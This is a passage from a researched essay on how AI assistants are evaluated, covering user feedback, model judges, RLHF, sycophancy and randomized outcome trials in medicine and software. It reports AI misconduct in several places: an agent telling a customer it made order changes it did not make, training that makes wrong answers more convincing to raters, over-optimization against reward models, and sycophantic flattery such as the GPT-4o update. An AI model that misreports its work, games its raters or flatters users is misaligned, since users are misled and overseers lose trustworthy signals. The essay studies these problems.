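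Few researchers collect this kind of evidence. Balepur and colleagues examined 31 papers on personalization from a major language-technology conference in 2025. All 31 used offline evaluation, and only two also ran studies with real end users. Eighteen used model judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable.

### Corrections in ordinary conversations

Interviews are expensive, but people also judge an assistant's replies without being asked, while they use it. They repeat a request that it misunderstood, point out a mistake, or ask whether it is sure. Earlier work had found this feedback too noisy to be much help. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested whether it can improve replies.

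They took 1,000 cases from real conversations where the user had complained about a reply. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, each revised each reply twice, once with the user's feedback and once without. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the feedback and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. In a separate comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the better of the two revisions. The last column below covers only the cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other one didn't.

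| Model that revised the reply | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Small | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Feedback helped both models, but the judge often didn't prefer the improved reply. When this happened with the large model, the judge preferred the reply that hadn't fixed the problem 63% of the time and called a tie the rest of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that revisions made without feedback were more likely to change only the style, and they think the judge overvalued polish.

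Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that the judge lacked information the user had supplied. The instructions for the comparison included the conversation and the two replies, but not the user's complaint. When the same model read the complaint, it could identify which reply had dealt with it.

The figures for real conversations are approximate. When people checked 63 of the model's decisions about whether a revision had fixed the problem, their agreement with the model was only 0.24, where 0 is chance. A revision can also be worse because it does what the user asked. If a user wrongly insists that a medicine is safe with alcohol, a reply that gives in counts as dealing with the feedback, but a judge should prefer one that doesn't give in.

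Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with errors they had planted. In one example, they altered a reply's command to delete inactive accounts from a database so that it would delete every account. People's agreement with the model about which errors had been fixed was much higher in this experiment, at 0.81. Feedback that explained the correction raised the large model's success rate from 86% to 96%. Even just "wrong" or "doesn't work" raised it by about three percentage points, and the small model's by about ten. When only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision 55% of the time for the large model and 81% for the small one.

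So the evidence that the judge has difficulty doesn't depend on the doubtful figures from real conversations, at least when the errors are hard for a strong model to find. But the model that planted the errors also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was always right. The experiment therefore shows how much a correct complaint helps, but not how often users' complaints are correct.

Neither experiment tests the user's private knowledge very directly. Before revising the real replies, the researchers removed feedback that applied only to the person who gave it. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model classified 48% of the feedback as useful to anyone with the same question, and a person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86% of them. The rest was a matter of taste or depended on the user's circumstances. Removing it makes sense for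 a developer who wants to improve the assistant for everybody, since most people who ask for pasta don't want a vegan recipe. But it also removes the cases where the user knew something no judge could have worked out from the request.

### Would better-informed judges close the gap?

One possible objection is that these judges only lacked information. A judge that knew about the neighbour's bedroom, for example, could have rejected the advice about the washing machine. If so, developers should give judges more context instead of relying on users.

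*When does Relevance Mean Usefulness and User Satisfaction in Web Search?* found that outside assessors could judge usefulness when they knew more about the search. Gemini 3.1 Pro could identify the better revision once it was given the complaint. The argument from private knowledge does not imply that a well-informed outsider must judge worse than the user, and on questions of fact such an outsider will often judge better.

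The best evidence that users know things other judges don't comes from MyScholarQA, where the judges had the same papers and reports as the users but still couldn't predict their complaints. A scientist's papers record what she has worked on, but not which parts she still cares about or how broad a survey she wants this week. The test was small, so this isn't conclusive, and in another study, GAUGE, model judges did match users' satisfaction.

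Even a judge that made perfect use of its information could get most of the context only from the user. The user would then supply facts instead of judging answers. This can save effort, because one profile can serve for many questions. One participant in the MyScholarQA study wanted to tell the system about themselves once and have it "act accordingly".

People may not know which facts to supply until they see a reply. Someone who wants a vegan pasta recipe may not say so because everyone at home already knows. When they see bacon in the ingredients, they can correct the reply in a few words. Asking users to judge an actual reply is therefore an easy way to find out which part of the context matters.

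A model can sometimes infer context that nobody has stated. In the early MyScholarQA trial, the model inferred one user's profile from the papers alone, and the user said, "It captures exactly what I have in mind but haven't expressed." But the researchers needed the user to tell them that the profile was right.

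## When users misjudge the answers they get

The value of a user's verdict on an answer depends on when, if ever, they can see the quality they are judging. A scientist reading a profile can tell whether it captures what she has in mind, but she can't tell from a report alone whether it leaves out the most important paper on her subject.

### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods in the same way. In 1970, Phillip Nelson separated search goods, whose quality a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer can judge only by using them. A shopper can see the colour of a shirt but has to open a tin of soup to taste it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same afterwards whether the appendix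 was diseased or healthy, and so has to trust the surgeon who recommended the operation.

An assistant produces all of these. If a user asks it to make an email shorter and more polite, the result is a search good. She can see whether the new version is shorter and sounds polite to her, so her rating is good evidence as soon as she gives it.

The advice about when to leave for the airport is an experience good, which means users can judge its quality only after using it. A rating given at eleven at night would record only whether the reply sounded sensible, and the reply that recommended 7:15 would probably get a high one. A rating given the next morning would be much more informative, although a single trip can also mislead, for instance if the airline happened to keep the desk open late.

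Suppose a man asks whether a supplement will lower his risk of a stroke, and the assistant wrongly says yes. If 95% of men like him would not have a stroke in the next ten years anyway, then 95% of those who take the supplement will have no reason to complain, and some will recommend it to their friends. This advice is a credence good, meaning that users can't judge its quality even after acting on it. Their ratings can show whether the explanation was clear, but almost nothing about whether it was true.

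The same reply can belong to different classes for different people. An experienced programmer may spot a mistake in code that a beginner discovers only when the program crashes. One reply can also have qualities from every class. The mother's family can see at once whether the birthday plan is affordable, and they will find out on the day whether the restaurant is open, but they may never know whether she would have preferred a different party. People can also misjudge help even after using it. Developers in a METR trial believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down.

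### Satisfied with a failed task

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared people's ratings of an AI agent's work with whether the agent had succeeded. In simulated customer-service conversations, the agent dealt with shop orders or airline bookings while a language model played the customer. A program then checked whether the agent had made the right changes in the database, and for the shop tasks a language model also checked some of what the agent had said. Three annotators, who did not know the outcomes, each read 150 conversations and rated them from 1 to 7 for satisfaction, respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return.

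The annotators' satisfaction ratings agreed well with one another, at 0.79. Two model judges' ratings correlated with the annotators' at 0.85 and 0.83. Developers usually test a model judge by how well it agrees with people, and by that test both judges were very good.

But the ratings were barely related to whether the customer got what they had asked for. The correlation with success was −0.15 for satisfaction and −0.13 for perceived helpfulness, and none of the five ratings had a correlation stronger than 0.17 in either direction. The annotators were satisfied with 40 conversations, but 23 of those (57.5%) had failed, about the same as the 57.3% failure rate across all 150 conversations.

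In one conversation, the customer wanted every pending T-shirt order changed to a small purple polyester v-neck. The agent reported that it had made both changes, and the annotators gave it an average of 5.5 out of 7. They could not see that it had left one pending order unchanged.

The result is less surprising given what the annotators saw and were asked to rate. They were not the customers and would never receive the order. They saw the conversation but not what the agent did in the database. The researchers asked them to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and pointed out that an agent can feel great without solving the problem, so the ratings partly reflect those instructions. A T-shirt order is an experience good, and the annotators rated it before delivery. A real customer who rated the same conversation a week later would have known that the shirt was wrong.

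Judges with more evidence did better. Bodhwani and colleagues gave a model the task and the agent's actions as well as the conversation, and told it to consider whether the agent had solved the problem. In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations, 40.2% failed overall, but only 20.0% of those this judge accepted had failed. When the model saw only the conversation and rated how the conversation felt, 32.7% of those it rated favourably had failed. But among the 150 conversations that people had rated, the judge with the extra evidence accepted 63, and 30 of those had failed.

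People can also miss a mistake when the conversation contains everything they need to spot it. In a separate set of conversations about mathematics, 12 of the 31 that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had a wrong answer. One problem was to find the total number of passes when eleven players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 11 × 30 = 330. The user rated the conversation 10 out of 10. A high rating was therefore a poor guarantee of a correct answer, but without the failure rate among lower-rated conversations, we can't conclude that the ratings were useless.

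### Advice for people whose partners spy on them

Someone who asks how to stop a partner from monitoring their phone has more at stake and can see less of the answer's quality. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two assistants made for survivors of abuse, Ruth and Aimee, on such questions collected from published research, Reddit and Quora. For each question, two researchers compared the replies with about three authoritative sources, such as guidance from organizations that support survivors.

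One study found that 86% of 268 replies were inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe in some respect. Some recommended a virtual private network (VPN) to defend against spyware already on a device, but a VPN hides the device's internet address and does not stop such spyware. Many did not warn that a sudden change could provoke an abuser.

The researchers then recruited 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each read five replies and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult following it would be. These ratings did not differ significantly between replies the experts had found faultless and flawed ones.

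Someone who reads that a VPN will help can't tell from the reply that the VPN leaves the spyware in place. Installing it may even reassure them, and if the abuser is careful, the monitoring may continue without the survivor ever finding out. For this user, the advice is close to a credence good, meaning one whose quality people can't judge even after using it.

However, the comparison included only 22 faultless replies, and three or four people rated each reply, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also asked about confidence and difficulty, not about whether the advice was right. A complete reply may be harder to follow than a flawed one because it has more steps and warnings, and participants complained 71 times that replies were overwhelming. They also rated answers to other people's questions, so they could only imagine how the advice would fit.

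The participants noticed some things that the replies had missed. They mentioned fear of the abuser's reaction 72 times in their comments. One participant objected to the suggestion of a separate phone plan because their spouse paid the bills and would ask why they wanted it. The experts had repeatedly found the same danger missing from the replies. Survivors could recognize it from their own lives, but they would not learn from that experience how a VPN affects spyware.

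### What training on approval does

A mistaken rating does more damage when developers train on it. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly, and raters approve all of its right answers and a share f of its wrong ones. The approval rate is

A = p + (1 − p)f

If a model answers half of its questions correctly, and raters approve all of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they approve 70% of the answers overall. Training could raise this to 80% by getting the model to answer 67% of the questions correctly. It could also leave accuracy at 50% and make the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 60% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, so training will tend to produce whichever is easier. This can happen without the model having any intention to deceive.

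Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds only 1 − f points of approval. For a search good, f is close to zero, so approval rises almost as much as accuracy does. But f may be close to one for a credence good, and then a more accurate model gets almost no extra approval.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that ordinary training on raters' choices, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), made wrong answers more convincing. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and were paid more for correct verdicts. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed correctness. In one experiment, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41%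 to 65%.

That experiment is no longer good evidence for the size of the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed these in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and the arithmetic above doesn't depend on the experiment. But it remains uncertain how often ordinary training has this result, and how strongly.

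Training can also go wrong because the reward model copies the raters imperfectly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). To have a known standard of quality, they used one large reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its choices. They then used best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As n grows, the chosen replies become less like what the model would normally write. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this difference and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n selection.

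With d as the square root of that divergence, the researchers found that the improvement in true quality over the starting model followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α represents how quickly quality improves at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes begin to cancel the gains. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the curve gives these values:

| Distance from the starting model, d | Change in true quality, R |
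|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

True quality peaks at d = α/(2β) = 5, returns to its starting level at d = 10, and then falls below it. The reward model's score can keep rising after the peak, so a developer who watches only that score may think the model is still improving.

These values of α and β are only illustrative, and best-of-n selection would not get near this peak in practice. Choosing from 100 replies gives a d of only 1.9, and reaching the peak at d = 5 would take about 200 billion. With a worse reward model, with a β of 0.25, the peak would come at d = 2, or about 150 replies. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting point, though its curve has a somewhat different shape.

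A better reward model reduces this loss because it copies the raters more accurately, but it copies their mistakes too.

### Sycophancy

People may also approve of a reply because it flatters them or takes their side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate or warranted. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Reddit's readers had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but on average the models told the writer they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

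The researchers then had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. Some used a version the researchers had made sycophantic, and the others used one that was not. On seven-point scales, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who chose between the two versions by users' ratings would have picked the sycophantic one.

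Nobody established who was right in these 800 conflicts, so the experiment shows that the assistant changed people's minds, not that it misled each of them. Someone who was blaming themselves unfairly may have needed the support. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave 804 people written dilemmas in which Reddit's readers had judged one party to be wrong. People who read sycophantic replies rated that party about two points more in the right, and again rated the replies 9% higher. Both experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. It found that even one conversation could make people less willing to take responsibility.

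Users know more than any rater about what happened in their own quarrels, but only from their own side. A reply can fit everything the user has said and still be bad advice because of what the other person would have said. The sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain why people became less willing to make peace.

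A few months before this research appeared, OpenAI accidentally released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025, and its training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

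OpenAI's automatic evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't identify sycophancy as the reason. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because of the users' positive response. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that this had been a mistake. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

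The episode does not clearly prove that thumbs-up ratings cause sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. It still considers user ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. User feedback was also among the signals it was watching over the weekend when it recognized the problem. One possible explanation is that people enjoy a single flattering reply but notice the flattery when every reply contains it. This fits OpenAI's shorter note on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

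### Correcting for raters' mistakes

One remedy is to ask experts, who can check answers whose quality users can't judge even after using them. For example, the researchers identified the useless advice about VPNs. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions and would block a release because of them even if trials with users looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

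Experts are too slow to check every reply. Prakash and colleagues had their experts look up several sources for each question, and assessed only one of the four models on every question. Developers therefore have to decide where expertise is most needed. They can reasonably rely on users to judge tone and clarity, and pay experts to check answers about medicines or spyware. But an expert who approves the advice to get a separate phone plan doesn't know who pays the user's bills, so some questions need both the expert's and the user's opinion. Testers' hunches can also be wrong, and a company that always follows them will sometimes hold back a model that would have served people better.

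Another remedy is to ask users later. In its shorter note, OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This suits experience goods, since the traveller knows much more after the flight than before it. It doesn't help the man with the supplement, who still can't tell after ten years whether it worked. A person who never apologized after a quarrel may still be just as sure they were right.

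Late ratings also depend on who answers. Suppose 1,000 travellers follow an assistant's advice and 100 of them miss their flights. If 40% of those who caught their flights answer a survey, but only 10% of those who missed them do, the developer receives 360 good reports and 10 bad ones, so the failure rate appears to be 2.7% when it was 10%. If angry travellers are more likely to answer, the survey will overstate the failure rate instead.

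Before raters decide, a developer can also show them a critique in which a second model points out possible mistakes. The mathematics tutor's error about the ball game shows why this might work. The better-informed model judge in the study by Bodhwani and colleagues gave that conversation 1 out of 7, while a person had given it 10 out of 10. A note such as "30 passes each for 11 players makes 330" would have made the hidden flaw visible and let the person check the total in seconds, without having to trust the critic.

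Critiques help less when the rater can't check them. A critique may correctly say that VPNs don't remove spyware, but a rater who knows nothing about either would only be trusting the critic instead of the assistant. Training the critic on raters' approval would also reward it for finding faults that sound convincing.

General warnings seem weaker than specific critiques. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, cite research on labels that tell users an assistant is sycophantic. The labels changed what users thought of the assistant, but did not reliably reduce its effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to repair a relationship. The researchers conclude that developers need to change the model itself.

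Their own method replaces the user's approval with the simulated approval of everyone affected. In one example, a user who is busy with research asks whether it's all right to have an AI write their reviews of other people's papers. The training then has four steps:

1. A copy of the model lists people with a stake in the matter and keeps the most relevant, here the papers' authors, the organizer in charge of the reviews, and the user's partner.
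2. The model writes several replies, some of them from those people's points of view.
3. The copy simulates whether each person, including the user, would accept or veto each reply. The authors might veto "Sounds like you need to prioritize self-care", but accept a reply that asks whether the user owes their colleagues a proper reading.
4. Training makes replies that everyone accepts more likely than replies that somebody vetoes.

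The method reduced how often models endorsed a stated intention to cause harm from 34.4% to 3.4%. On general requests for advice, the gap between how often models and people endorsed the user's actions fell from 17.8 to 8.0 percentage points. The researchers also tested the model on pairs of posts in which each party to a conflict told their side. The model cleared both parties of blame in 62.9% of the pairs before training and 26.6% afterwards. This test is useful because a developer can detect the inconsistency without deciding who was right.

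The main results come from models much smaller than the leading assistants, and another language model classified the replies. After training, the model still sided with the writer in 34.1% of the conflicts where Reddit's readers had found the writer at fault, down from 75.0%. The model also simulates people using only what the user has told it. If a man describes a quarrel with his sister and leaves out the money he owes her, the simulated sister won't mention it either.

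## Measuring what people achieve with an assistant

An outcome is what happens after a user acts on a reply, such as whether a traveller caught their flight, measured separately from the user's opinion of the reply. To learn whether advice about a quarrel with a sister helped, a developer would have to find out what happened afterwards, and preferably hear from the sister too.

A good outcome doesn't show that the assistant caused it, because most travellers catch their flights without advice. People who choose to consult an assistant may also be more careful than those who don't. An outcome trial deals with both problems by randomly assigning people to work with or without the assistant and comparing the results. Suppose 90% of 1,000 travellers with the assistant catch their flights, compared with 88% of another 1,000 without it. The best estimate of the assistant's effect is two percentage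 points, regardless of how many people in the first group believe they would have missed their flights without it.

### Members of the public with medical questions

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a trial of this kind with 1,298 adults in the UK, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by Bean, Payne and colleagues. Each participant handled one or two of ten medical scenarios as though they were at home. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

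The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or a control group with no assistant. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The first two columns below show how the models did alone, and the third shows how often they mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant.

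| Model | Right course of action, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of participants with a model. If participants with a model named a relevant condition a third of the time, the control group would have done so about 47% of the time.

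The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants, which suggests that participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. One user with symptoms of gallstones never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

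In about half or more of the conversations that mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking the right suggestions than someone choosing at random. One participant relied on the fact that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

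The models also made mistakes. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, but a doctor would have asked the second about that. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the final one. The models' 95% therefore measures how well they do after someone else has collected the facts.

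Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. The models could score over 80% on medical exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of participants got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did not do well on the same scenarios as people. Several methods for teaching assistants to ask questions rely on simulated users, so their results may also overstate how well the assistant works with real users.

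Participants' opinions were also a poor guide to how well they had done. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had performed no better.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and its models are long out of date. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* said that the models in ChatGPT had since become significantly better at health questions, citing internal data. However, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, independently tested 22 ChatGPT models without users and found no overall improvement with newer ones. The most accurate model was right 74% of the time. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also cites an independent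 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, a later product, which recommended care within a day or two for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. It would take another trial to show what people would achieve with the newest models.

The trial found no improvement over the control group in choosing the right course of action, but it could have missed a small one. With 600 responses in each group, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points, and less chance of detecting a smaller difference. The participants also weren't ill. Somebody with a real headache can notice things that no scenario mentions and has more reason to read the reply carefully, but may also be too frightened to do so.

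An earlier trial found a similar gap among doctors. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work on up to six difficult cases with or without GPT-4 in late 2023. Other physicians graded both the reasoning and the diagnosis without knowing which group each answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, though from only three attempts at the cases and with instructions the researchers had refined beforehand.

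Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians might have prompted the model badly. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, nobody tested this or their other explanations. The gap is not inevitable. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial of 92 physicians that ended in April 2024, those with GPT-4 scored higher on questions about how to manage a patient's care.

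### Developers who thought they were faster

Software developers use AI tools for hours every day, so one might expect them to know whether the tools help. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this for METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The measure was

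S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. The researchers adjusted S for the forecast difficulty of each task, because the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when they used AI, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

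A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it. A developer who believed that AI had saved 20% would have thought the task would take 149 minutes without it. Developers could observe the 119 minutes, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. Their forecasts for individual tasks had correlations of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general.

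Fixing the tasks in advance mattered because developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI. Measuring output by lines of code would have shown a large benefit.

Becker and colleagues caution that the developers knew their large, mature projects unusually well, and that AI might save time on new or unfamiliar projects. They also couldn't rule out that some developers had accepted slower work because AI made it easier. The developers used tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

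METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero change, and METR considers both results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

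Withholding tasks from a trial can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would cut five of them to half an hour each but not speed up the others. AI would reduce the total from 20 hours to 12.5. If the developer submits only the five tasks where AI doesn't help, the trial will show no saving.

METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report their time on any one task. METR believes AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026 and that its estimates are probably too low, but it can't tell by how much. The first trial may have had some of the same problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

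METR is planning shorter, more intensive experiments, and trials that give everyone the same tasks. In the meantime, it has surveyed 349 technical workers, although its first trial shows why their answers should be treated with caution. In the results, published in May, the workers typically thought AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

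### Code that nobody uses

People can work faster without producing much more of what others want. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to unsupervised agents, recorded 180% more changes to code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can install.

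The researchers then looked at four large marketplaces for applications. New applications had become more common overall since mid-2025, but the total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any marketplace. The extra applications may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Demirer and colleagues think that human work, such as reviewing code, holds back the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version of their model, let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, both starting at 1. With equal weights, the output is

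Y = [(X⁻³ + H⁻³) / 2]^(−1/3)

If X rises by 180% to 2.8 and H stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise Y only to 1.26.

This was not a randomized trial, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to get busier. To check for this, the researchers matched developers on 12 weeks of earlier activity and ran the same analysis on tools without AI. They could judge the quality of the software only indirectly, and their data leave out most of the software companies write for internal use. Still, the estimated benefit is 180% when measured by changes to code and zero when measured by use of the finished product.

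### Slow trials and the choice of outcome

Bean and colleagues' results appeared almost 16 months after they finished collecting data, and by then OpenAI had phased out the model they tested. A developer who releases a new version every few weeks can't wait that long. METR also expects trials to become more expensive as models improve, because somebody has to do the work without AI for comparison, and the extra time that takes will keep growing.

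Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure. Bean and colleagues measured both whether people named a relevant condition and whether they chose the right kind of care. A patient who rightly goes to hospital but names the wrong condition fails the first test and passes the second, and most people would care more about the second. For developers, METR now prefers to measure value rather than speed, since AI can quickly build an elaborate data display that a researcher didn't much need. But its survey defines value as whatever the worker, their team or its leaders would find valuable, so each respondent has to decide what counts.

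This choice includes when to measure. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long randomized study of assistants that either sought or avoided a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking version made people feel better immediately after a conversation, but this benefit faded and their psychological and social health did not improve. That version would have looked better in a trial that ended on the first day.

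### A plan for one tenancy dispute

Suppose a housing charity wants to know whether an assistant helps tenants whose landlords haven't repaired their heating, like the family with the broken boiler and the unauthorized dog. It could randomly assign half of the tenants who contact it to the assistant and half to its existing web page, while letting both groups phone an adviser in an emergency. *High-Volume Plaintiff-Side Counsel and Single-Appearance Eviction Cases in Philadelphia* (2026) cites a precedent for randomized trials in this field, a 2001 experiment on legal counsel for poor tenants in New York's housing court.

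No single judge can assess everything in a reply, so the charity would divide the work:

| Judge | When | What to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A program | Before the tenant sees the reply | Do names, dates and sums match what the tenant entered? Does each law it cites exist, and is it in force? |
| A housing adviser with a rubric | Within a few days, for a sample of replies | Is the law right for this kind of tenancy? Does the reply leave out an urgent step, or suggest one that could lead to eviction? |
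| The tenant | At once | Is it clear? Are the facts right? Does the letter reveal anything that could cause trouble? |
| A follow-up call | After a month | Did the tenant send the letter? Is the heating working, and since when? What did it cost, and has the landlord threatened eviction? |

Automatic checks could do more where the law consists of clear rules. *Logical Lease Litigation* (2025) presents a system in which a language model extracts the facts from a case description and a separate logic program applies New York's rental rules to them. The second step is easy to inspect. But neither step can account for a ban on pets that the tenant hasn't mentioned, so the adviser should also read the tenancy agreement, with the tenant's permission.

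The tenant's confidence in the letter can't replace the adviser's check. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024), people in the UK rated how willing they would be to act on legal advice, and they gave a language model's advice higher ratings than lawyers' advice. The experiment didn't test whether acting on the advice would have worked.

But people do act on what assistants tell them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following an assistant's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. The charity therefore needs the follow-up and can't rely on stories that tenants volunteer. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about using AI for legal problems and found that 44.1% of the housing posts described a favourable outcome, the highest share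 of any area of law. Nobody verified these outcomes, and there was no comparison group, so some landlords might have given way anyway.

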